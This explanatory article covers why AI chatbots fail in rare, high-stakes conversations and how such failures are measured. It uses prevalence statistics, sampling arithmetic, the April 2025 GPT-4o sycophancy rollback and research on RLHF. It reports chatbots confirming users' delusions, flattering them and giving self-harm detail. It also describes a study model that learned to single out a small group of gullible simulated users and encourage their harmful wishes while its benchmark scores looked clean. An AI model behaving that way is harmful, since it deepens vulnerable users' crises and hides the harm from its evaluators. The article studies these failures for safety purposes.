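# Why rare, high-stakes conversations are hard for AI chatbots, and how such failures are measured

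## What rare, high-stakes conversations are and how often they occur

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are programs that answer messages in ordinary language. They run on large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Most people use chatbots for work, writing and everyday questions. A few users come to them when they are thinking of killing themselves, believe that strangers are stealing their thoughts, or want to hurt someone. These are *rare, high-stakes conversations* because they make up a very small share of a chatbot's traffic and a bad reply can cause serious harm.

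### The kinds of conversation at issue

Some users tell a chatbot, and sometimes no one else, that they mean to end their lives. Sophie Rottenberg, the 29-year-old subject of NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), told the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts before her death, but did not tell her therapist, her parents or her best friend. A chatbot might fail someone in that position by describing a method, polishing a farewell note as if it were any other piece of writing, or missing a hint that the person is suicidal.

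When a user has psychosis (a loss of contact with reality, often with fixed false beliefs) or mania (abnormally high energy, often with grandiose ideas), the main danger is that the chatbot will agree with them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of Claude conversations, found a cluster of exchanges in which users read technical glitches and social media activity as proof of a conspiracy against them. Claude answered with words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN", and the stories then grew more elaborate. ChatGPT users describe their own spirals in CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*.

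OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes emotional reliance as an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real relationships, well-being or obligations. Any harm builds up over weeks, and no single reply has to be shocking.

Threats to other people are hard to recognise for a different reason. Many people discuss violence innocently when they ask about the news, write crime fiction or study wars. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), a single message may look harmless even when the pattern across a long conversation, or across several, does not. Trained staff review the accounts that OpenAI's software flags, and the company notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. It gives no figure for how common such conversations are.

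The last kind is medical emergencies, such as an overdose or an infant with a high fever, where bad advice can delay treatment. The high-stakes questions in Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) included some about medication dosage and infant care. Some users said they turned to Claude because they could not reach or afford a professional. A wrong answer is riskier for them because there may be nobody else to correct it.

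### How developers train and test a chatbot

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. They first train a language model on a very large body of general text, after which it can continue almost any passage but has no settled way of dealing with a person. They then teach it how to behave with users, a stage called *post-training*. They show the model examples of good replies, and they ask people to compare replies to the same message and pick the better one. A second model, the preference model, learns from these choices to predict which replies people will like. Developers use its scores as a reward and adjust the chatbot so that high-scoring replies become more likely, which is called reinforcement learning. Sharma and colleagues note that companies now also add artificial conversations generated from a written description of how the model should behave. In a December 2025 account of its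 safeguards for users in distress, Anthropic said that it uses both human preferences and artificial conversations, and that its in-house experts advise on what Claude should do in sensitive conversations.

Before releasing a new model, developers run it on test conversations and grade its replies. Often the grader is a *judge*, a language model that compares each reply with a written policy. Some of Anthropic's tests for suicide and self-harm consist of a single message, some run over many turns, and in others the new model continues a real conversation that an older model may have handled badly. These are *targeted evaluations*, which contain only conversations of one rare kind, usually chosen to be hard. A *representative evaluation* uses a sample meant to mirror ordinary traffic, so a score on one is a poor guide to performance on the other. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025),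 a supplement to the safety document released with that model, says the company built its tests around cases that its existing models were not yet handling ideally, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

### How many people and how many messages

*Prevalence* is the share of users, conversations or messages that belong to a given kind. OpenAI published the most useful public figures on it in October 2025. For each of three kinds of conversation, the company estimated the share of weekly active users who show signs of the relevant problem and the share of all messages that do.

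The number of people each share represents depends on the total number of users. Sharma and colleagues cite a 2025 figure of over 800 million weekly ChatGPT users, and OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reports that the number had passed one billion by September 2026. The last column below assumes that the shares stayed the same between those dates.

| Kind of conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People a week, at 800 million users | People a week, at 1 billion users |
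|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 | 700,000 |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |

Adding up the rows would overcount, because some people show signs of more than one problem. With a billion users, the total is between 1.5 million people, if one of the larger groups includes everyone in the others, and 3.7 million, if no one is in more than one group. OpenAI called these figures initial estimates that may change materially. Because prevalence is so low, even small errors by the detection software change them considerably.

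The message shares are three to seven times smaller than the user shares. A person counts for the whole week after a single worrying conversation, while most of what that person writes in the week may concern homework or a job application. The relation is simple. If the average user sends *n* messages a week, and an affected user sends *k* messages that show the problem, then

share of messages = share of users × *k* / *n*.

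For psychosis and mania, *k*/*n* is 0.01/0.07, or one seventh. For emotional attachment, it is one fifth. If the average user sent 30 messages a week (an invented number), an affected user would send about four that show signs of psychosis or mania, or six that show attachment. The same calculation doesn't quite work for suicide, because OpenAI used different definitions for users and messages. The user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and thoughts of suicide without a plan.

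From a weekly figure of 0.15%, we can only tell that between 0.15% and nearly 8% of a stable user base is in crisis at some point during a year. The low end assumes the same people are in crisis every week, and the high end assumes they are different people each week.

Anthropic counts conversations rather than messages or users. Its broadest figures come from *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), which covers about 4.5 million conversations. About 2.9% were "affective", meaning the user came for emotional or psychological reasons such as relationship advice, coaching, counselling or company. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5%. A year later, the company's study of personal guidance found that users asked what they should do in their own lives in roughly 6% of a large sample of conversations. This doesn't show that the share doubled,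 because the later definition includes questions about careers and money, which need not be emotional.

Crises are much rarer than this. Sharma and colleagues had language models grade 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. About one in 300 showed severe vulnerability, meaning that the user was in acute crisis or had badly impaired judgment. About one in 1,300 (0.076%) were rated as having severe reality distortion potential, meaning that Claude confirmed a delusional belief or supplied made-up information. In 0.048% of conversations, there were signs that the user had taken on a distorted belief, for instance by acting on it. The researchers consider this figure a minimum, because a user who acts on a false belief may never come back to mention it. At the same rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 300,000 with a severely vulnerable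 user and 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential.

These counts leave out most conversations with people planning violence, because the study's first filter dropped conversations in which the user showed malicious intent.

The two companies' figures are hard to compare because severe vulnerability covers more than suicide and psychosis, Claude's users differ from ChatGPT's, and each company graded its own traffic with its own definitions. Still, all the crisis figures fall between one message in 10,000 and one conversation in 300, so it seems safe to say that these conversations are well under 1% of traffic on general-purpose chatbots. Anthropic points out that the share may be quite different on services built for companionship or therapy.

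Talking to a chatbot about mental health is not unusual. Bodner, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support*, found published estimates ranging from 3% to 70% of AI users and settled on 27%, while warning that the underlying studies differ in their data and definitions. Most of those users are presumably not in danger. Crisis conversations are far outnumbered by conversations about stress, sadness and sleep, which use many of the same words.

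### Prevalence times conditional failure rate

How often a chatbot fails in conversations of a given kind depends on two quantities. One is prevalence. The other is the *conditional failure rate*: how often the model replies badly, given that the conversation is of that kind. The overall failure rate is their product:

overall failure rate = prevalence × conditional failure rate.

Anthropic's guidance study gives both factors for a milder problem, sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. About 6% of conversations sought personal guidance, and Claude was sycophantic in 9% of those, or about 0.54% of all conversations (one in 185). Anthropic used the same calculation to choose relationships as the first topic to work on. Claude was sycophantic most often in conversations about spirituality, at 38%, compared with 25% for relationships. But relationships made up 12% of guidance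 conversations, so sycophantic conversations about relationships were 3% of the guidance total, a third of all the sycophancy found. Spirituality would have had to make up about 8% of guidance conversations to match that.

It is not always clear which of the quantities a published figure measures. OpenAI's 0.07% for psychosis and mania is a prevalence. It describes the users, so a better model would not change it directly. The 0.076% for severe reality distortion potential is almost the same number, but it also depends on Claude's behaviour, because a conversation gets that label only if Claude confirmed the delusion or made something up. That makes it much closer to an overall failure rate, which a better model could bring near zero even with the same users.

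Conditional failure rates come from tests in which every conversation is designed to be of the kind being studied. Transluce, a research group that evaluates AI systems, reported one such test in August 2026, in which language models played people with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. The newest chatbots reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of these conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for the older models GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. If prevalence stays the same, a drop in the conditional rate from 75% to 15% cuts the overall failure rate to a fifth of its previous level.

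Multiplying Transluce's percentages by OpenAI's 0.07% would not give a reliable estimate of the number of people harmed. Transluce designed many of its simulated users as difficult edge cases, so its conversations are probably harder than the average one behind OpenAI's figure. Transluce's percentages also count conversations, while OpenAI's figure counts people in a week.

### Two kinds of rarity

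A failure can be rare because the situation that triggers it is rare. Few users are manic in a given week, but a model may still flatter most of those who are. The older models in Transluce's test behaved roughly this way.

A failure can also be rare because the model usually handles the prompt well. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt occasionally gets a bad reply. Anthropic's December 2025 results come closer to this pattern. When a single message showed clear risk of suicide or self-harm, three of its models responded appropriately between 98.6% and 99.3% of the time. The weakest of the three gave about one bad reply in 70, and the best about one in 140.

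Rare conversations and rare mistakes in common conversations can produce the same overall failure rate. Suppose a chatbot fails in one conversation in 100,000. Perhaps one conversation in 10,000 is of a dangerous kind, and the chatbot mishandles a tenth of them. Or perhaps one in ten is of some familiar kind, and it mishandles one in 10,000 of those. A random sample of traffic would turn up equally few failures in both cases. But a targeted evaluation with 1,000 conversations of the relevant kind should find about 100 failures in the first case and most likely none in the second. The first problem therefore requires more conversations of the right kind, while the second requires a great many replies to the same prompts, or some way to estimate a probability too small to observe.

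Rare situations and rare bad replies often occur together. The users in Anthropic's single-message test are already in a rare situation, and bad replies to them are also rare.

### Weighing stakes against frequency

A failure rate does not measure how much harm the failures cause. Multiplying the rate by the average harm per failure gives the expected harm. That average has to include all the bad replies that change nothing, as well as the few that contribute to a death.

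Suppose a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day (all the numbers here are invented). Ten million of them ask for household tips, and the chatbot gets 1% of those wrong. Each of these 100,000 failures wastes a few minutes, which we can count as one unit of harm, for a total of 100,000 units. Another 10,000 conversations involve a user in crisis, and the chatbot handles 5% of them badly, which makes only 500 failures. If each does 1,000 units of harm on average, they add up to 500,000 units, five times the total from the bad household tips. The crisis failures do more total harm as long as the average one does more than 200 times the harm of a bad tip.

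Fixing a rare failure can also do more harm than good if it makes ordinary conversations worse, because there are so many more of them. Suppose the developer halves the crisis failures, which prevents 250,000 units of harm, but the retrained model now sends some ordinary users to a helpline for no reason, which does one unit of harm each time. If that happens in 0.1% of the other conversations, it does about 100,000 units of harm, and the change is worth making. At 0.5%, it does about 500,000 units, and users as a whole are worse off than before. The break-even point is 0.25%, or one ordinary conversation in 400.

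## Why ordinary testing misses rare failures

If a developer tests a chatbot on 1,000 conversations and finds no serious mistakes, such mistakes are probably uncommon. But the chatbot may then answer a billion messages a day, and a mistake far too rare to turn up in the test could still happen thousands of times daily.

### How large a test has to be

Let *p* be the chance that the chatbot answers a randomly chosen message badly. The chance that it answers one message acceptably is then 1 − *p*. If the messages are independent of each other, the chance that it gets through *n* of them without a single failure is

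(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A developer who has just seen *n* acceptable replies doesn't know *p*, but can work out which values are hard to believe. The convention is to reject any value that would have produced a clean test less than 5% of the time. The largest value that survives is the one for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. So *n* × *p* is about 3, and the upper limit on the failure rate is

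*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reading reports of operations without complications. It works well for more than about 30 trials. After 60 operations without a death, the rule puts the risk of death at no more than 5%, and the exact formula gives 4.9%.

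Now take a kind of crisis that accounts for one message in 10,000, which is OpenAI's estimate for messages with possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose the chatbot answers 5% of these messages badly (an invented figure). The overall failure rate is 0.0001 × 0.05 = 0.000005, or five failures per million messages. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, a tester needs about 3/0.000005 = 600,000 random messages. Smaller samples will probably look clean:

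| Random messages tested | Chance of seeing at least one failure | Upper limit on the failure rate if none appears |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 3,000 per million |
| 10,000 | 5% | 300 per million |
| 100,000 | 39% | 30 per million |
| 600,000 | 95% | 5 per million |
| 1,000,000 | 99.3% | 3 per million |

A tester who starts with conversations of the right kind and grades one reply in each needs only about 3/0.05 = 60 of them. The test is 10,000 times smaller because the calculation no longer includes prevalence.

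At a billion messages a day, the same chatbot would fail about 5,000 times. According to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, people were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025. At that volume, the same failure rate would mean about 12,500 failures a day.

Test sets are far smaller than this. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) put the typical one at hundreds to thousands of prompts. They note that a test can mislead because its prompts differ from those users will send, but that even a test with perfectly matched prompts would still be too small. They therefore estimate the chance of failures that no tester has yet seen.

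Measuring how often failures happen also takes far more messages than seeing one failure. Suppose an update doubles the conditional failure rate in the example, from 5% to 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, a developer would need about 4.7 million random messages for each version of the model, or about 430 conversations of the right kind.

All of this assumes that messages are independent, which messages from the same person are not. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, if 600,000 messages came from only 6,000 people, the sample would include about four people with such signs. A developer could not learn much from so few people, however many messages they wrote.

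A developer might use the rule of three to set upper limits on both prevalence and the conditional failure rate, then multiply them to get a limit on the overall rate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* explains that the result is more pessimistic than the 95% label suggests, because each limit is already cautious. This error is on the safe side because it overstates the risk.

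A more dangerous assumption is that the tester recognises every failure. If the tester notices only a fraction *d* of the bad replies, the chance of a test that finds no failures rises to (1 − *dp*)ⁿ. At *d* = 0.5, the tester in the example needs 1.2 million messages instead of 600,000. If the tester doesn't check for the fault at all, *d* is zero, and no number of messages will reveal it.

### How averages hide rare groups

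Even if a test includes rare conversations, developers usually combine the results into a single score. In a representative test of 10,000 prompts, one would be from the crisis in the example, and a model that failed only that prompt would score 99.99%.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a model that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.87 overall. But 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set already had a chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. The model scored 0.94 on those patients and 0.77 on patients without a drain. An untreated collapsed lung can kill, while a treated one is usually harmless, so the model did worse on the patients who most needed it. The researchers call such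 unrecognised groups within a dataset *hidden stratification*.

Rare groups were not always hard for the model. In a second set of X-rays, of bones and joints, metal implants made up only 11% of the abnormal cases, but the model scored 0.98 on them, against 0.91 overall. It scored 0.76 on degenerative joint disease, which made up 43%. Joint disease is visually subtle, and many of its labels in the dataset were wrong. A developer who checks only the smallest groups could therefore miss the one on which the model does worst.

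Language models have the same problem with averages. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) covers models from five families and 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Its measure, Harmony, is high when a model does about equally well across a benchmark's subject areas. On benchmarks with low Harmony, removing some questions from the overrepresented areas changed overall scores substantially. A developer can avoid the problem by reporting each group separately, but industry leaderboards rarely do this, according to *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of how models handle uncommon material.

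Users' ratings are an even worse guide, because some people like the replies that harm them. Sharma and colleagues studied Claude conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Those with a moderate or severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions got a thumbs-up more often than average. Only some users choose to give ratings, so the result may not hold for everyone. Complaints are also unlikely to reveal these failures, because most users who had acted on a false belief that Claude confirmed expressed continued belief and no regret.

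Companies also run *A/B tests*, giving two versions of a product to different groups of users and comparing the results. Among 100,000 users, about 70 would show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. If the new version drove all 70 away, the share of users who came back would fall by 0.07 percentage points, and chance alone could easily move it by more than that. If the new version reinforced their delusions and they came back every day, the company would count their return as a small improvement.

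Williams, Carroll and colleagues deliberately produced an extreme version of this failure in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They further trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on ratings from simulated users, some of whom talked to it as they would to a therapist. In one run, only 2% of these users would reward the model for encouraging a harmful wish, such as a return to drugs, and the background descriptions of that 2% suggested they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to identify them and encourage their harmful wishes, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

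The researchers then tested the model on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language. Its scores were no different from before the harmful training. Adding ordinary safety data to the training could improve the benchmark scores without removing the harmful behaviour from the therapy conversations. But a judge reading the therapy conversations could recognise the harm. All the users were simulated, and the researchers chose what they would reward. The experiment shows that benchmarks can miss a failure aimed at 2% of users, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in real products.

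### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a failure of this kind in April 2025. GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's default model, and the company regularly updated its personality and skills. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first public statement on the episode.

Within days, OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which describes how the company checked an update before release. Automated tests measured maths, coding, chat performance and personality. Safety tests, which could block a release, mostly concerned malicious users, though some covered questions about suicide and health. Experienced staff also talked to the model for a while to see whether anything seemed wrong, which the company called a "vibe check". Finally, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test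 and looked at their ratings, their preferences between replies and how much they used it.

The April update did well on nearly all of this. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that engineers built many candidate versions. They then picked a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety and tried those on users. Four employees said that users preferred the replies of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

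The exception was the vibe check. OpenAI says that some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off" and some were more worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a more specific warning. They report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language, and that three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts say that staff raised concerns before the release and that the company went ahead because users liked the update.

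OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although the company's written principles for its models discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. The company was researching related problems, including emotional reliance, but had not added that work to its release checks. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24 and finished it the next day. Users quickly complained that ChatGPT praised them too much. When one jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT said the idea had potential. According to OpenAI, the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. To limit the damage, the company changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation late on Sunday. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which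 took about 24 hours.

The rollback was only a partial fix. It restored GG, a version from late March, though OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding.

OpenAI traced the problem to several changes that had each looked helpful when tested alone. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also used these ratings, among other measures, to decide whether the update was good.

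OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems with personality, reliability and honesty as possible reasons to block a launch. It said it would block a launch on staff judgment alone if necessary, even when A/B results looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early, improve its automated and A/B tests, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations. The company added that many more people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year before, and that this use had not been a primary focus.

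### Failures that more samples would not have caught

GPT-4o's flattery was common enough to appear in a small sample, although the episode is often cited as an example of what testing misses. If a model flatters users in one reply out of ten, 30 replies are enough for a 95% chance of seeing it, and OpenAI's testers and A/B users must have seen far more than 30. In the formula above, *d* was close to zero for the automated tests because none of them graded for sycophancy. The A/B test did pick up the change in behaviour, but OpenAI interpreted it as a good sign.

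The serious harm was rare, and OpenAI was not looking for it either. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and, as the law required, child exploitation material, but were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. In March, before the HH update, Altman and other leaders had received many emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. The Times later found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases don't show how common such crises were or how many of them ChatGPT caused.

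A modest search would probably have found some of these users. If OpenAI's later estimate of 0.07% also held in the spring of 2025, a week's conversations from 10,000 random users would have included about seven people with possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the model reinforced delusions in half of the relevant messages, testers would have needed about 60,000 random messages for a 95% chance of seeing it, a tenth of the number in the earlier example. A judge model instructed to look for this behavior could review that many messages much more easily than people could.

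In 2020, before ChatGPT existed, outside developers could already build products on OpenAI's language model, including Replika, an app for creating AI friends. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, was alarmed that vulnerable people were trusting the technology. In a small targeted test, she asked the model about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes gave disturbingly detailed guidance. Krueger told the Times that some of the harm to users from training chatbots to keep people coming back was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen."

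Several lawsuits accuse OpenAI of ignoring known risks. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that Altman overruled the safety team before GPT-4o's original launch in 2024 and squeezed months of safety testing into a week. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Florida's attorney general said the company had ignored internal and external warnings. Eight more states sued in October, alleging that OpenAI rushed out one model after another with too little safety testing (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The states also cite some models' sycophancy as evidence that the company was trying to increase engagement and make users dependent.

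These allegations come from parties who want to win, and the public record doesn't settle them. If the claim about engagement is right, better sampling would have made little difference, because the company would have been measuring the behaviour and wanting more of it. The claim about rushed testing is more ambiguous, because extra months would have helped only if staff had spent them on the right conversations. At five failures per million messages, a tester who reads 1,000 random messages a day would take about 200 days on average to see the first failure.

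Rarity may still have made the warnings easier to overrule. In April 2025, the people who wanted to release HH had data from thousands of ordinary users, while those who were uneasy about it had only an impression. A few hundred test conversations with simulated vulnerable users could have given them data too. That data would not have settled the decision, since a company can measure a harm and still accept it. In October 2025, after OpenAI had released a safer model and begun searching for conversations about suicide, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that his message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

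## Why training leaves models weak in rare situations

Developers who sample ordinary traffic get each kind of conversation in proportion to its frequency, so rare conversations are scarce in both training data and random tests. Researchers disagree about how much of the models' bad behaviour in rare situations this scarcity explains.

### How frequency enters the training loss

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so as to reduce the *loss*, which measures how far the output is from what the developer wants. Developers normally average the loss over all training examples. If *p*₁ is the share of examples that belong to the first kind of conversation and *L*₁ is the average loss on them, and so on for the other kinds, then

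*L* = *p*₁*L*₁ + *p*₂*L*₂ + *p*₃*L*₃ + …

At each step, the training program calculates which small changes to the parameters would reduce *L*. The result is also a weighted sum, in which the changes that would help each kind are multiplied by that kind's share. So a kind with share *p* supplies roughly a share *p* of the training signal, and somewhat more while the model handles it badly, because large errors produce large changes.

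Suppose a kind of conversation makes up one training example in 10,000, and a change to the model's parameters lowers the loss on everything else by 0.001. The change lowers the average loss unless it raises the loss on the rare kind by about 10 or more. On the scale developers commonly use for choosing between two replies, pure guessing gives a loss of 0.69, so an increase of 10 would be disastrous for those users. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) also starts from the observation that minimising an average leaves language models prone to very bad outputs on a small set of rare inputs.

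Each kind of conversation's share of the training data matters only if the kinds compete. A model with enough capacity and unlimited examples could reach the lowest possible loss on every kind at once, however the kinds were weighted. Real models learn from limited data for a limited time, so the shares affect how well they learn each kind.

Developers can also give rare examples more weight in training. *PVminerLLM2* (2026) describes a system for extracting information from what patients write, trained with more weight on examples with rare labels. In the basic version, an example gets a weight of 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of times its rarest label occurs in the data. This restores the influence of rare examples but adds no information. A model trained with ten such examples, each counted a thousand times, may learn their accidental features.

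### Ten comparisons out of 100,000

Suppose a developer draws 100,000 messages at random from traffic, generates two replies to each and asks people which is better. If a topic accounts for one message in 10,000, as psychosis and mania do on ChatGPT, the developer will get about 10 comparisons on it, though chance could easily make it 5 or 15. Those comparisons have to represent a man who thinks his neighbours are spying on him, a woman who hasn't slept for four days and wants to invest her savings, and everyone else with symptoms of psychosis or mania.

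Some of the ten will probably be wrong. When clinicians graded replies to sensitive conversations for OpenAI, they agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. If every reply has a correct grade, and clinicians make mistakes independently and equally often, that level of agreement means each of them is wrong 13% to 18% of the time. At that rate, one or two of the ten comparisons would point the wrong way even if experts made them all. (This is only a rough guide, since comparing two replies is a different task from grading one.)

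Most raters aren't clinicians. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists expertise, culture, fatigue and the wording of instructions among the influences on people's choices. It also notes that people may prefer a cautious answer when safety is at stake but dislike the same caution in casual conversation. A rater who mistakes a manic message for a cheerful one may therefore pick the more enthusiastic reply.

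The preference model that learns from these choices is also called a *reward model*. It gives each reply a score, *r*, and the usual formula converts the scores of replies A and B into the chance that a person would prefer A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B)).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a response that leads by two points has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the model's scores until these chances match people's choices as well as possible.

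A reward model scores every conversation, even one unlike any in its training data. For an unfamiliar conversation, it has to rely on features that predicted people's choices elsewhere, and some of these are unreliable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives length as an example, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that raters sometimes prefer a fluent wrong answer. *Circuit-Aware Reward Training* (2025) argues that the parts of a reward model that respond to rare cases receive too little training, which makes their scores overconfident and inconsistent. The chatbot can then learn to produce replies that the reward model mistakenly scores highly.

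The reward model also keeps some of the leanings of the language model it was built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, Llama-based models tended to favour words about freedom and achievement, while Gemma-based ones favoured words about love and relationships. The researchers then trained pairs of reward models on the same comparisons, using between 13,000 and 106,000 from one dataset. More data narrowed the gap, but reducing it substantially took roughly 100,000 comparisons. In a further test, reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from the other two after 100,000 comparisons.

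The experiment used one-word answers about values, so we can't infer from it how many comparisons a reward model needs for conversations involving psychosis. It does suggest that ten comparisons would leave the original language model's leanings mostly intact. Those leanings could help or harm the user, depending on the model.

An average accuracy score hides such failures in a reward model just as it does in a chatbot. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes how training also makes the chatbot's replies less like those that people originally compared, so the reward model has to judge unfamiliar replies as well as unfamiliar situations.

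### Habits that carry over from ordinary chats

All conversations use the same parameters, so training on common conversations also changes how the model behaves in rare ones. We can estimate the effect of a single small training step. Let *g* be a kind's gradient, the list of numbers that shows how steeply its loss rises with each parameter, and let *η* be the size of the step. Then

change in the rare kind's loss ≈ −*η* × [*p* |*g*rare|² + (1 − *p*) *g*rare · *g*common].

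The first term in the brackets is the effect of the rare examples, and the second is the effect of all the other examples. The second term is positive if training on both kinds changes the parameters in similar ways, and negative if it changes them in opposite ways.

Suppose the two gradients are equally long, and let *c* measure their agreement on a scale from −1 to 1. The brackets are proportional to *p* + (1 − *p*)*c*. When *p* is one in 10,000, even a very slight conflict between the gradients, with *c* below about −0.0001, means the step makes the model worse at the rare kind. If *c* is slightly positive, the common examples help the model with the rare kind more than the rare examples do.

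The habits a chatbot learns from ordinary conversations probably help in most respects. A chatbot that has learned to write clearly and take an interest in people's problems can use those skills with someone in crisis. Habits of agreement and encouragement are more dangerous. A user who describes a plan for a bakery usually wants some enthusiasm, so when replies are compared in training, an enthusiastic one will often win. A manic user may describe a plan to end world hunger by Friday in much the same tone, and the same enthusiasm could do harm.

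Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how training strengthens this habit. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that uses a reward model's scores. In an idealised version, the trained chatbot gives each reply with a probability proportional to

original probability × e^(*βr*),

where *r* is the reply's score and *β* is how strongly training favours high scores. Suppose that before training, a model agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time and corrects it 80% of the time (invented figures). If e^(*βr*) is four times larger for the agreeing replies, both become equally likely. Doubling *β* squares the factor to 16, and the model then agrees 80% of the time. If the model almost never agreed to begin with, there would be little to amplify.

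To test whether real reward models favour agreement, the researchers used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a reply. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. When the researchers generated several replies to these prompts and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy increased with the number of replies. The same procedure reduced sycophancy on the remaining prompts. The questions tested general knowledge and did not involve delusions, but a reward model trained on few examples of delusions may score agreement with them the same way.

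Training on ordinary chats may also make a chatbot's replies bland. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* reports that reward models learn mostly from common cases, and that training on their scores can push a chatbot towards generic replies that leave out rare but important details.

Short training examples are another problem because some dangers appear only over time. In a long conversation, the chatbot's input includes its own earlier replies. A chatbot that has encouraged a user fifty times is continuing a text full of encouragement, and one-message training examples contain no such history.

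Public data on crises offers little help with this. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) describes a dataset of mental health messages labelled by clinicians, but every message is simulated and none is part of a conversation. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) found that 73 questions in public tests of health AI, or 0.39% of the total, mentioned suicidal thoughts. That is a larger share than in ChatGPT's traffic, but 62 of the 73 came from forum posts and only nine from tests built around conversations.

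Users' ratings are unlikely to make up the shortage. If users rate one message in a hundred (an invented figure), a topic that accounts for one message in 10,000 will supply one rating per million messages. People in crisis may rate even less often, and someone who goes to hospital after a conversation is unlikely to return to rate it. Williams and colleagues add that people may approve of a reply whose harm appears only later. Shapira and colleagues suspect that raters are more likely to reward agreement when they wrote the prompt themselves, because they may believe the mistake in it. That would be a serious problem when deluded users rate replies about their own delusions.

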